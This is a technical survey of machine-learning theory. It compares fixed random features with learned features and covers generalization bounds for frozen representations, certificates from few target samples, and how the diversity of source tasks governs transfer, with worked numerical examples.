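These lower bounds assume Gaussian inputs and may not hold for other distributions. Older work avoids this assumption but requires exact representation. The dimension complexity of a class of functions with values ±1 is the smallest k for which some map φ into k dimensions can represent every function in the class. That is, each function h must have head weights w such that h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) at every input x. For the three functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ of two ±1 inputs, the dimension complexity is three. Fixed features may still be useful when the dimension complexity is large, because in practice a small error is acceptable.

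Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, define approximate dimension complexity as the smallest dimension k for which a random map φ, drawn without knowledge of the target, gives every function in the class a linear head whose loss, averaged over the draw, is at most ε. They describe a class of functions of n bits whose approximate dimension complexity for classification error is at most of order n⁴/ε, while its exact dimension complexity is at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0.

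Under squared loss, large lower bounds still hold after the change of definition. Suppose the n inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A parity is the product of a subset of the inputs, such as x₁x₂, so there are 2ⁿ parities. Each has a mean square of one, and they are uncorrelated. A linear head on k features can only produce predictions in a subspace of at most k dimensions, so the fractions of each parity's mean square that it can fit add up to at most k. Its average squared error over the parities is therefore at least 1 − k/2ⁿ. With n = 30, reducing that average to one half takes at least 2²⁹ features, or about 537 million, whatever those features are.

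Kamath and colleagues used a similar argument to strengthen the theorem on ReLU neurons. They showed that under Gaussian inputs, the number of features must be exponential in d however large the head weights are, as Yehudai and Shamir had conjectured. The approximate dimension complexity for a given input distribution also sets a lower bound on the number of training samples a kernel method needs, even with infinitely many fixed features. A kernel method fitted to n samples always returns a combination of n functions, one for each sample, so it can do no better than a map into n dimensions.

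These results use squared loss and a chosen input distribution. Kamath and colleagues explain that an equally strong bound for classification error is hard to prove because, for an explicitly described class, such a bound would settle a question about the size of a simple kind of circuit. That question was a major open problem in complexity theory in 2020.

### A separation that holds for every input distribution

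Whether learned features help at all can depend on the inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) studies inputs composed of patterns from an unknown dictionary, as an image is composed of lines and shapes. The label depends only on how many of q relevant patterns are present. If each relevant pattern is correlated with the label, and some further conditions hold, gradient descent on a two-layer network of polynomial size reaches any desired error.

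The comparison is with a head whose weights have length at most B, on top of any N features with values between −1 and 1 that are fixed before the data arrive. For some distribution in the same family, every such head has a hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, of at least p(1 − √(2N)·B/2^q), where p is the frequency of each irrelevant pattern. With q = 41, a million features and B = 1000, this bound is within one part in a million of p. But the network loses its advantage if all patterns appear independently with probability one half, because then no polynomial-time algorithm that uses the data only through noisy averages, a common model of gradient training, can do even slightly better than guessing.

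In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (October 2026) proved that learned features can have an advantage under every input distribution. Earlier that year, Feldman and colleagues had asked whether any natural gradient-based method that learns a class under every distribution must take time at least proportional to the class's dimension complexity. They specified "natural" because researchers have built special networks that can imitate any learning algorithm, including one that solves parities by linear algebra. Parities have high dimension complexity, but this does not by itself give learned features an advantage, because standard gradient training probably cannot learn parities efficiently.

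Barzilai's inputs are strings of d = m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a conjunction that requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and the label is +1 if the input satisfies at least one of the m conjunctions. Patel (2026), drawing on work by Razborov and Sherstov, had shown that the dimension complexity of this class is 2^(Ω(m)). Barzilai proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns the class under every input distribution, with expected classification error at most ε, in time exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))). For fixed ε and large m, this is far smaller than 2^(Ω(m)).

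The network contains a separate group of neurons for each block. These neurons receive the block's bits and their negations, together called literals, and a literal is active if its value is 1. Training has two stages:

1. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the first layer, using a batch of labelled examples and only the sign of each derivative. Every weight with a nonzero derivative thus moves by exactly one. While computing the derivatives, the algorithm adds random noise to each neuron's bias, separately for each example.
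2. It freezes the first layer and trains the head by stochastic gradient descent, with one new example per step. This stage is a convex problem, as with random features.

In rare cases, the noise in the first stage makes a neuron useful by switching it on for a few positive examples and off for all the others. The gradient step then adds one to the weight of every literal that is active in at least one of these positive examples, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Afterwards, each active literal that was absent from all the selected examples lowers the neuron's input by one, so the neuron in effect counts unfamiliar literals. If the selected examples all satisfy the block's conjunction, none of them contains a literal that violates it. The count therefore includes every violation in a new input, along with some unfamiliar literals that don't violate the conjunction. By combining many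 such neurons with different biases, the head can estimate whether there are any violations.

The exponent m^(2/3) comes from a trade-off in r, the largest number of unfamiliar literals the construction allows in an input. The construction needs about m²/r selected examples, and the chance that the noise selects the right ones falls exponentially with their number, so a small r makes success unlikely. It also needs a polynomial of degree about √r to distinguish zero violations from any number up to r, and the width of the network grows exponentially with that degree. Both exponents are about m^(2/3) when r = m^(4/3).

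The construction is special in that the network's structure matches the blocks of the problem, and the proof relies on noise in the biases and a single sign-based step. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without noise can achieve something similar. The running time also grows faster than any polynomial in the input dimension, so the network is fast only compared with the fixed features. If all the hidden constants were one, the advantage would begin only at m ≈ 10⁸.

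The lower bound also uses the exact definition of dimension complexity, so the fixed map must represent every function in the class correctly on every input, while the network may misclassify a fraction ε of them. The theorem therefore does not exclude a much smaller fixed map that is approximately right. The first stage uses the labels for little more than selecting positive examples. A wide enough layer built from unlabelled inputs would probably work for the whole class under a given distribution. The network's advantage would then be over features chosen before seeing any inputs, not over features learned without labels.

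### Training a fraction of the neurons

An engineer can also train some of the hidden neurons and leave the rest random. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, analyse a two-layer network with k hidden neurons, of which a proportion P is trainable. The head is always trainable. They bound the squared error of the best such network, for every target in a certain class of smooth functions, by a constant times

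[(P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · k/log(k/δ)]^(−α),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random neurons. The exponent α depends on how quickly the class can be approximated by adding features. The constants κ₀ and κ₁, both at least one, measure how badly the distributions of the fixed and trainable neurons match what the class needs. A fixed neuron therefore counts as only 1/κ₀ of an ideally placed one.

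Their main example uses inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and ReLU neurons with biases as features. An initialization scale τ ≥ 1 makes the random biases larger relative to the other weights. They derive α = (d + 2)/(d − 1), κ₀ = 4√2·τ(d + 1)/d and κ₁ = 1. For d = 5 and τ = 10, about five in six random neurons have a bias larger than their weight vector. On the sphere, these neurons are either always off or purely linear, so they add little beyond what a linear function provides.

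For these values, α = 7/4 and κ₀ = 4√2 · 10 · 6/5 ≈ 67.9. Relative to its value at P = 0, the bound is

(1 + 66.9P)^(−7/4).

Relative to its value when all neurons are fixed, the bound is 3.74^(−7/4) ≈ 0.099 at P = 0.041 and 67.9^(−7/4) ≈ 0.0006 at P = 1. Making about 4.1% of the neurons trainable therefore gives (1 − 0.099)/(1 − 0.0006) ≈ 90% of the total improvement in the bound. In a network of 1000 neurons, 41 trainable neurons and 959 fixed ones count as about 55 ideal neurons, compared with 15 when all are fixed.

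The 90% figure refers to the absolute reduction in the bound. With 4.1% of neurons trainable, the bound is still about 160 times as high as with all of them trainable, so training the rest could matter a great deal where high accuracy is the goal. The 4.1% threshold also depends on a cautious choice of κ₀. He et al. prove that the actual mismatch in the limit lies between about 17 and 34, and using these values instead of 67.9 gives a threshold between 8% and 16%. A better initialization also raises the threshold, since there is less mismatch to repair. For d = 20, the threshold is 10% at τ = 10 but 56% at τ = 1.

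A few trainable neurons in an early layer can also make frozen later layers more useful. In a three-layer example by He and colleagues, the target depends on x₂² and x₃², but the random first-layer neurons almost always respond to x₁ alone. Four trainable first-layer neurons can compute |x₂| and |x₃|, and 40 frozen second-layer neurons can then use these values to approximate the squares. This lowers the error bound from 0.11 to 0.00003. A two-layer network with the same number of hidden neurons, four of them trainable, has a bound of 0.0014.

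All these bounds concern approximation. He and colleagues prove the general rate by drawing the trainable neurons from an ideal distribution, and they do not analyse whether gradient descent would find equally good ones. Their experiments, on functions of one or two variables and networks with up to 15 layers, also mostly show rapid early gains, but they measure training error on dense grids of thousands of points. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover generalization from a few target samples, where each trainable neuron adds d + 1 weights to estimate. With d = 1000, the 41 trainable neurons would add about 41,000 weights to a head that has only 1000.

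## What a few target samples can and cannot repair: bounds for a given frozen representation

The lower bounds for random features hold however much target data the head is trained on. With only 50 or 500 target samples, fitting the head adds further error. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a bound that includes both the error from the representation and the error from fitting the head (Theorem 2). It holds for any frozen representation, trained or random, that was chosen without using the target samples.

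### The bound

Suppose that the target labels follow f₀(φ*(x)), possibly with noise, for some ideal representation φ* and head f₀. The engineer has a frozen representation φ̂ instead, and picks from a class F the head f̂ with the lowest training error on n_T samples. Let the loss lie between 0 and B, and let it change by at most L·t when the prediction changes by t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the target samples,

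R(f̂∘φ̂) − R(f₀∘φ*) ≤ D(φ̂) + 16L·G(F) + 8B·√(ln(2/δ)/n_T).

D(φ̂) is the worst-case representation difference. It refers to a family F₀ of possible target heads, which has to include the true one. For each f₀ in F₀, take the best head in F on top of φ̂ and measure how far its risk exceeds the risk of f₀∘φ*. This is the representation error for that task, and D(φ̂) is its largest value over the family:

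D(φ̂) = max over f₀ in F₀ of min over f in F of [R(f∘φ̂) − R(f₀∘φ*)].

The head-complexity term, G(F), is the largest Gaussian complexity the heads can have on any n_T possible feature vectors. If the heads are linear and both their weight vectors and the features have length at most one, G(F) is at most 1/√n_T. The last term covers the chance that the target sample is unrepresentative, and it grows slowly as δ shrinks.

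Quadrupling n_T halves the confidence term and, for most classes with a fixed number of parameters, the head-complexity term. D(φ̂) depends on φ̂, and therefore on how well the source tasks determined the features, but not on n_T.

Since D(φ̂) allows the best head for each task, φ̂ can differ from φ* without harm. If φ̂ contains the sum and the difference of two features where φ* contains the features themselves, a linear head can undo the mixing, as long as F allows large enough weights. The head learns to do this during ordinary fitting on the target samples. But no head can recover information that φ̂ has lost.

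### Why it holds

The proof compares the trained head f̂ with f̃, the head in F that has the lowest true risk on φ̂. The excess risk splits into

[R(f̂∘φ̂) − R(f̃∘φ̂)] + [R(f̃∘φ̂) − R(f₀∘φ*)].

The right-hand bracket is the representation error for this particular task, so it is at most D(φ̂) by definition. The left-hand bracket is the estimation error. Writing R̂ for the training error, and leaving out φ̂ for brevity, it equals

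[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̃)] + [R̂(f̃) − R(f̃)].

The middle bracket is never positive because f̂ has the lowest training error in F. The head f̃ does not depend on the target samples, so R̂(f̃) is an average of n_T independent losses with mean R(f̃). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, R̂(f̃) − R(f̃) is at most B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n_T)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

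R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) needs more care. The engineer chose f̂ because it did well on these samples, so its training error is biased downwards. The proof therefore bounds the largest gap between true risk and training error over all heads in F at once, an argument known as uniform convergence:

1. Replacing one target sample changes the largest gap by at most B/n_T. By the bounded differences inequality, the gap then exceeds its average by at most B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n_T)), except with probability δ/2.
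2. The average of the largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, the result from Bach's book used earlier.
3. The loss changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, so the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the heads.
4. Rademacher complexity is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times Gaussian complexity.

The terms add up to D(φ̂) + 2.5L·G(F) + 1.4B√(ln(2/δ)/n_T). Tripuraneni and colleagues bound both outer brackets by the uniform gap and keep larger constants, so they get 16 and 8. They also prove a refined version in which the confidence term depends mainly on how much the losses vary, so it can be much smaller when the heads' losses are nearly constant.

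### The linear version

For squared loss, the faster 1/n_T rate mentioned earlier holds for the estimation error even if the features are imperfect. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, prove this for Gaussian inputs and a linear representation (their Lemma 3.7). Let the target be w·(B*ᵀx) plus noise, where the k columns of B* are perpendicular and have length one. The learned matrix B̂ has the same form but may span a different subspace. The distance between the two subspaces is the sine of the largest angle between them, so it is 0 if they coincide and 1 if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. For a single output, and up to constant factors, the excess risk of least squares on the frozen features is at most

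‖w‖²·λ·dist² + σ²(k + ln(1/δ))/n_T

with probability at least 1 − δ, where λ is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction. The lemma requires n_T to be at least a constant times k + ln(1/δ). With several outputs, k in the noise term becomes the total number of weights in the head.

The squared distance here corresponds to D(φ̂). The two are equal if the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and F₀ contains all unit-length heads, because the worst-case target then lies along the true direction that the learned subspace captures least.

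Zhang and colleagues use the lemma to show how standardising the data can damage a representation. Whitening rescales inputs so that they are uncorrelated with unit variance, and it often helps training. Suppose every task depends on x₁ + x₂, the source inputs have unit variance, and the target's x₁ has variance 9. After whitening, the network learns the feature v₁ + v₂ from the source tasks, where v₁ and v₂ are the whitened inputs. On the target, v₁ is x₁/3, so the label is 3v₁ + v₂. The squared correlation between the feature and the label is 16/20, so a head on the frozen feature misses 20% of the signal's variance, however many target samples it is trained on. Without whitening, the frozen feature x₁ + x₂ would have been exact.

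### Five frozen features or a hundred raw inputs

We can compute exact values instead of bounds in a small Gaussian example with d = 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs, k = 5 frozen linear features, σ² = 1 and a target vector θ of length one. Let b be the share of θ's squared length that lies outside the frozen subspace.

The head sees only the part of the signal inside the subspace. The part outside has variance b and is independent of the five features, so to the head it is just more noise. The head is therefore doing ordinary regression on k features with noise variance σ² + b, and its excess risk is

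b + (σ² + b)·k/(n_T − k − 1).

Least squares on all the inputs has excess risk σ²d/(n_T − d − 1) when n_T is at least d + 2. Both formulas follow from a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which gives the exact risk of least squares on any subset of Gaussian inputs. The theorem also applies to any subspace, because independent standard Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after a rotation.

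With fewer samples than inputs, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and their theorem covers the one with the smallest norm. With 50 samples, the excess risk of this fit is 0.5 + 50/49, or about 1.52, which is worse than always predicting zero (1.00). The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, ridge regression on all inputs with the best possible penalty. Its values come from a standard approximation for large d and n_T, (√(1 + 4γ²) − 1)/(2γ), where γ = d/n_T.

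| n_T | Frozen, b = 0.3 | Frozen, b = 0.02 | Frozen, b = 0 | Least squares, all inputs | Ridge, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.448 | 0.136 | 0.114 | 1.520 | 0.78 |
| 150 | 0.345 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 2.041 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.322 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.503 | 0.30 |
| 1000 | 0.307 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.10 |

Least squares on all inputs does worse with 150 samples than with 50. When n_T is close to d, the data barely determine the weights, and least squares fits the noise by making them very large. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected risk is infinite when n_T is between d − 1 and d + 1.

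With b = 0.3, even the frozen head needs at least 16 samples to beat the constant prediction of zero. It then improves quickly, but gains almost nothing between 300 and 1000 samples because its excess risk is already close to 0.3.

Setting the two formulas equal and simplifying gives the sample size at which least squares on all inputs catches up:

n_T = d + 1 + σ²(d − k)/b.

The curves cross at about 418 samples for b = 0.3 and about 4,850 for b = 0.02. For b = 0 they never cross, and with plenty of data the frozen head's excess risk is about a twentieth of the other's. More noise also favours the frozen head. With σ² = 4 and b = 0.3, the crossing moves from 418 to about 1,370.

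Ridge regression overtakes the frozen head earlier, at about 275 samples for b = 0.3. For b = 0.02, the crossing drops only to about 4,750 samples, because the penalty has little effect when there are nearly fifty samples per weight.

The best number of features also depends on the number of target samples. By the same formula, adding a feature to a frozen representation lowers the risk only if the feature captures more than (σ² + b)/(n_T − k − 1) of the target's variance. In the example with b = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.03 with 50 samples but only 0.0013 with 1000. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with 100 inputs whose squared weights fall off like 1/j², a noise variance of 0.04 and 40 samples. Their formula gives least squares a total risk of 0.166 with the five strongest inputs, 0.119 with the strongest fourteen, which is the best choice, and 0.234 with the strongest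 thirty.

An engineer could not find out that b is 0.3 from the five features and the labels alone, because a task with σ² = 1 and b = 0.3 produces the same data as one with σ² = 1.3 and b = 0. The engineer would need the raw inputs to see that part of the apparent noise is signal.

### What a large bound leaves open

D(φ̂) is a maximum over target tasks, and few tasks may come near it. Suppose the ideal representation has five perpendicular features, and the frozen one gets four right but replaces the fifth with an irrelevant one. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance and heads of length one, D(φ̂) is 1, the same as for a representation that gets all five wrong. But a task that does not use the fifth feature has no representation error, and the average error over randomly drawn heads is 0.2. A smaller family F₀ gives a smaller D(φ̂), but the engineer then has to know that the target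 task belongs to it. In practice nobody can compute D(φ̂) exactly, because φ* is unknown.

A large upper bound does not prove failure on a given task, but the formulas in the worked example are exact.

The constants are a more practical problem. In the most convenient case, where L = B = 1, the weight vectors and features have length at most one, and D(φ̂) is zero, the sample terms in the published theorem add up to about 31/√n_T at 95% confidence. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative until n_T reaches about 984, and guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.1 takes nearly 100,000 samples. With the smaller constants from the proof above, the bound drops below 1 at 28 samples, and about 2,700 are enough for 0.1. Much of the looseness therefore comes from how the published proof handles constants, but 2,700 samples are still too many for a few-shot guarantee.

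For neural networks, the factors can be much worse. Tripuraneni and colleagues work out an example with a deep tanh network as the representation and linear heads. The target part of the bound is M⁶/√n_T, up to constants and logarithms, where M limits the size of the weights in the representation's last layer. Doubling M multiplies this term by 64, so bringing it back down takes 4,096 times as many target samples. They think the dependence on M can probably be improved.

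Classical bounds based on Rademacher complexity are often vacuous for modern networks (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025), meaning that they exceed the largest possible error.

Authors sometimes use such bounds to explain gains that the bounds do not account for. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) describes a network pretrained on survey data from 357,709 children in 44 countries, then fine-tuned to predict whether a child's development was on track. With 50 target samples it reached an average AUC of 0.65, against 0.61 for gradient boosting (a standard method for tabular data) trained from scratch. Fahim and Karim explain the gain with a bound for a linear head on a frozen encoder, of order √(k/n_T) plus representation error. The gain may well be real, but with k = 64 and n_T = 50, √(k/n_T) is 1.13, so the bound is vacuous unless the hidden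 constant is well below one. The encoder was also not frozen, because fine-tuning updated all layers, and it gave the head more inputs than the 11 features in the raw data.

### Certificates from frozen features

Several groups have tried to get usable numbers by bounding only quantities they can measure. The resulting certificates bound a classifier's total error, so they do not separate noise, representation error and estimation error.

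The most direct certificate for frozen features comes from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They split the labelled target data into reference examples and evaluation examples. To classify a new image, they find the reference images with the closest features and take a majority vote, so there is no head to train. If the classifier makes a fraction e of errors on n_e evaluation examples, then with probability 1 − δ its true error p satisfies

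e·ln(e/p) + (1 − e)·ln((1 − e)/(1 − p)) ≤ [ln(7/δ) + ln(n_e + 1)]/n_e.

The 7 pays for trying seven different numbers of neighbours. The number of weights in the network does not appear anywhere.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a pretrained ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights had a measured error of 18.0% and a certified limit of 20.1%. With random weights, the same network had a measured error of 63.3% and a certified limit of 65.8%. The network's size and the amount of target data were the same, so the 46-point difference in the certified limit comes from what pretraining put into the features. Network size made little difference on ImageNet, which has 1000 classes. Two versions of an image encoder called DINOv2 had almost the same certified limits there, 23.1% with 304 million weights and 23.5% with 1.1 billion.

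These certificates needed many labeled CIFAR-10 images, about 10,000 for evaluation and about 40,000 more as reference examples. With 100 evaluation images and the same measured error of 18%, the formula would give a limit of about 38%. A smaller reference set would probably raise the measured error as well.

Sample size also explains why the gap between measured and certified error grew from about 2.2 to 5.5 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images, which leaves 2,000 for evaluation, and the formula gives a gap of about 5.5 points for 2,000 images. Göring and colleagues instead attribute the larger gap to the harder setting.

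### Compression bounds

A different route limits how much information the target data can put into the model. Suppose that an engineer fixes a code for models in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and the trained model takes ℓ bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n_T)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, allowing a failure probability of 2^(−ℓ)δ for a model with an ℓ-bit codeword. For a prefix-free code, these probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all models at once, including the one that training selects.

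Anything the engineer fixes without the target data adds no bits to the model's description, so for a frozen representation only the head counts. If the head takes 20 bits to describe, the gap between its error on the target samples and its true error is, at 95% confidence, at most about 0.10 with 900 samples and 0.29 with 100. For a network of 5.5 million weights stored at 32 bits each, the bound with 1,248 samples would be about 220, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

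Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, apply this idea to related tasks. They train a small set of directions in the space of all the network's weights, rather than freezing layers. All tasks share these directions, and they describe each task's network by its coordinates along them. For 30 versions of a digit-recognition task with shuffled pixels, the networks together needed 950 trainable numbers, or about 32 per task. Training each network separately in a random subspace needed 400 per task for similar accuracy.

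Encoding the tasks together saves more bits. For 60 tasks on census-type data with five coordinates each, the joint code took 1,124 bits, or fewer than 19 per task, while separate codes took 43 per task.

The shared directions are already fixed for a new task, so they do not increase the bound. Zakerinia and colleagues note that these directions may be unable to express what the new task needs, which is the representation error again, so they add some random directions and train the coordinates along both kinds. For a vision transformer with 5.5 million weights, trained on tasks made from CIFAR-10 with about 1,250 samples each, the bound on the error was 0.283 with the shared directions and 0.700 without them. The shared directions lowered the bound for all eight combinations of data and network, but sometimes it stayed too high to be of much practical use. For one smaller network on tasks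 made from CIFAR-100, the bound fell from 0.982 to 0.848.

### Guarantees from a hundred examples

Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, obtained guarantees with only 100 target examples. They start with several copies of a pretrained network, each fine-tuned on a different task, and build a network for the new task from a weighted sum of the copies' parameters. Training chooses only the coefficients of this sum, which can be as few as one per copy.

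Their guarantees use PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a distribution Q over models. The classifier draws a new model from Q for each prediction. The bound compares Q with a distribution P that the engineer fixes before seeing the data, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n_T/δ))/(2(n_T − 1))).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved Q away from P, and it stays small if there are few mixing weights. Even if the KL is zero, the square-root term is about 0.20 with 100 samples at 95% confidence, so this formula cannot guarantee a smaller gap for any method.

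In the image experiments, the copies came from CLIP, a model with about 88 million weights pretrained on images and their captions. For handwritten digits, a merged network with one mixing weight per copy had a test error of 0.135 and a certified limit of 0.360. Using a separate set of mixing weights for each layer lowered the test error to 0.113 but raised the limit to 2.57, which guarantees nothing. The test error still improved, so the vacuous bound would have been a poor reason to reject this network. Kim and colleagues then used half of the 100 examples to choose P and the other half to train and certify, which gave a limit of 0.309 and a test error of 0.117.

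Kim and colleagues' main results cover only the tasks where merging worked, which were five of the eight image datasets and a subset of the language tasks. The rest are in an appendix. An error bound below 100% can also be higher than the error from random guessing. The language model Mistral-7B had a certified error of 0.584 on a yes/no task about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, where a coin toss would have an error of 0.5.

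*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are generally still much weaker than an estimate from held-out data. With 100 labels, holding out data also has a drawback, since it leaves fewer examples for training. On the five image datasets, Kim and colleagues usually obtained better bounds from their method than from training on half of the data and testing on the rest. With up to 4,000 examples, they could certify a test error within five percentage points of the training error on all five datasets.

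## How source tasks determine the quality of the representation

Target data cannot reduce D(φ̂), the largest representation error over the possible target tasks, so a transfer theorem has to link low error on the source tasks to low error on a new task. The early theorems assume that all tasks come from one population. Later ones assume that the source tasks, taken together, use every feature the target may need.

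### Tasks drawn from one population

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) calls the population an environment, meaning a probability distribution over tasks, such as all problems of telling one handwritten character from the others. Baxter mentions an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

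He scores a representation by the risk of the best head on a new task, averaged over the environment. If T and n_S are large enough, then with probability 1 − δ this score exceeds the average training error on the source tasks by at most ε, for every representation in the class at once. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 130,000 source tasks with at least 6,400 samples each, even for the simplest possible class.

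For features computed by a neural network, the required number of tasks grows in proportion to b, a measure of how complex the possible feature maps are. The required number of samples per task grows like a + b/T, where T is the number of tasks and a is the number of samples a task would need if the right features were known. With many tasks, most of the samples each task needs go toward fitting its own head.

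The guarantee covers only the average error over new tasks. If it limits the average error of the best head to 0.05, up to 10% of new tasks could still have an error of 0.5 or more. An engineer with one particular target task therefore knows only that its error is probably below 0.5.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened the analysis. For a linear representation and heads of length at most one, their bound on the average excess risk on a new task is about

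k·√(tr Σ/T) + √(k·λ/n_T),

leaving out constants and a confidence term of order 1/√T. Here tr Σ is the total variance of the inputs and λ is their largest variance in any direction. With a thousand inputs of unit variance and k = 10, the first term drops below one only when T exceeds k²d = 100,000.

The first term does not depend on n_S, the number of samples per source task, so the error from learning the representation shrinks only like 1/√T for new tasks. If the engineer keeps the source heads and applies the network to the source tasks themselves, this error shrinks like 1/√(n_S·T).

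### Why more samples per task may not help

A better proof cannot remove the 1/√T term if the tasks are related only by being drawn at random from the same distribution. Maurer and colleagues give an extreme example in which each task consists of a single input with a single label. Every further sample from a task repeats the first, so T tasks provide exactly as much information as T samples from one ordinary learning problem. In general, an error of order 1/√T is unavoidable in such a problem, or 1/T if the class contains an exact solution.

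Rare features cause the same difficulty in more realistic environments. Suppose that 1% of tasks depend entirely on a certain feature and the rest ignore it. The probability that 100 randomly drawn source tasks include none that use the feature is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, even unlimited samples per task reveal nothing about the feature. The next task needs it with probability 1%, so the average loss is about 0.4% of a task's signal. With T source tasks, the average loss at the worst-case rarity is about 1/(2.7·T), and only more tasks can reduce it.

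Such a bound does not explain common practice. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that most applications of transfer learning use a few source tasks with very many samples each.

### Coverage instead of chance

In 2020, Du and colleagues replaced the random draw of source tasks with conditions on the tasks themselves. In the linear case, every task has the form y = w·(Bᵀx) + noise with the same B and a head w of length about one. The inputs must not have heavy tails, and four more conditions apply:

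1. The source heads cover all k feature directions about equally. Formally, the squared smallest singular value of the matrix of source heads is at least a constant times T/k.
2. The source inputs cover the target inputs. In every direction, the variance of each source task's inputs is at least c times that of the target's inputs. It is enough if this holds for a constant fraction of the source tasks.
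3. The target head is random and does not favour any direction much more than the others.
4. There are at least 2k source tasks, n_S is well above d, n_T is well above k, and c·n_S is at least n_T.

With high probability, the expected excess risk on the target is then at most a constant times

σ²·[kd·log(κn_S)/(c·n_S·T) + (k + ln(1/δ))/n_T],

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance, over all directions and source tasks. All n_S·T source samples now help to learn B.

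The proof starts from the fact that the fitted network's training error is no higher than the true network's. Rearranging this inequality shows that the fitted source predictions can differ from the true ones only as far as the free weights can fit the noise. There are about kd free weights in B and kT in the source heads, so the average excess risk on the source tasks is about σ²(kd/(n_S·T) + k/n_S). Since the source heads cover all directions, a large error in any feature would raise this risk. Condition 2 extends the bound to the target's inputs with an extra factor of 1/c, and fitting the new head adds the usual k/n_T. Condition 4 compares the two sample sizes so that the remaining term, k/(c·n_S), is no larger than k/n_T.

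In the running example, with d = 1000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, fifty source tasks with 10,000 samples each give kd/(n_S·T) = 0.02. The error from fitting the head on 500 target samples is also 0.02, so collecting many more source samples would gain little. These figures leave out the constants, the logarithm and c.

Du and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for nonlinear representations, with a complexity measure of the class Φ in place of kd, but this bound requires all tasks to have the same input distribution.

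### Task diversity

Tripuraneni and colleagues extended the idea to general losses and heads. They define the average representation difference on the source tasks as

S(φ̂) = average over t of min over f in F of [R_t(f∘φ̂) − R_t(f_t∘φ*)],

where R_t is the risk on source task t and f_t is its true head. This is the representation error of φ̂, averaged over the source tasks. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every representation φ′ in the class Φ satisfies

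D(φ′) ≤ S(φ′)/ν + ε.

Diversity thus bounds the target error in terms of the source error. If ν = 0.1 and ε = 0, the worst target error is at most ten times the average source error.

The end-to-end theorem has three ingredients. Uniform convergence over the whole class of composed networks shows that S(φ̂) is small for the network that fits the source data best. Diversity turns this into a bound on D(φ̂). The bound for a fixed representation then adds the cost of fitting the target head. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the target is at most

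(1/ν)·√[(C(Φ) + T·C(F))/(n_S·T)] + √(C(F)/n_T) + ε,

where C(Φ) and C(F) are the sizes of the two classes. As n_S grows, the first term vanishes even if T stays fixed, so the 1/√T barrier is gone. If T grows while n_S stays fixed, the first term levels off at √(C(F)/n_S)/ν. The proof needs a rule for splitting the complexity of composed networks into one part for φ and one for the heads. The published constant for the source part is 4096, so the theorem describes how the error scales and does not predict its size.

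Let A be the matrix with one row for each source head. For linear heads and squared loss, if target heads have length at most one, we can take ν to be the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T and ε to be zero. This eigenvalue is zero when there are fewer source tasks than features.

The smallest of the k eigenvalues, ν, is at most 1/k when the source heads have length one, because the eigenvalues then add up to one. Du and colleagues' condition 1 keeps ν within a constant factor of this maximum. Even then, the error on the worst target can be about k times the source average. Their condition 3 removes this factor by averaging over target heads, and without it their bound can be up to k times larger.

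### An example with three features

Suppose the true representation consists of three uncorrelated features with unit variance. Each diagonal entry of AᵀA/T is the mean squared weight that the source heads put on one feature. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, ν is the smallest diagonal entry.

When no source head uses the third feature, ν is zero. A representation with the first two features then fits the source tasks perfectly whatever its third coordinate is, and more source samples don't change this. For the target head (0.6, 0, 0.8), the signal has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so a frozen representation whose third coordinate is unrelated to the missing feature loses 64% of it. With d = 1000 and linear features, a random direction in the third coordinate would recover on average only about 0.1% of the missing feature's variance.

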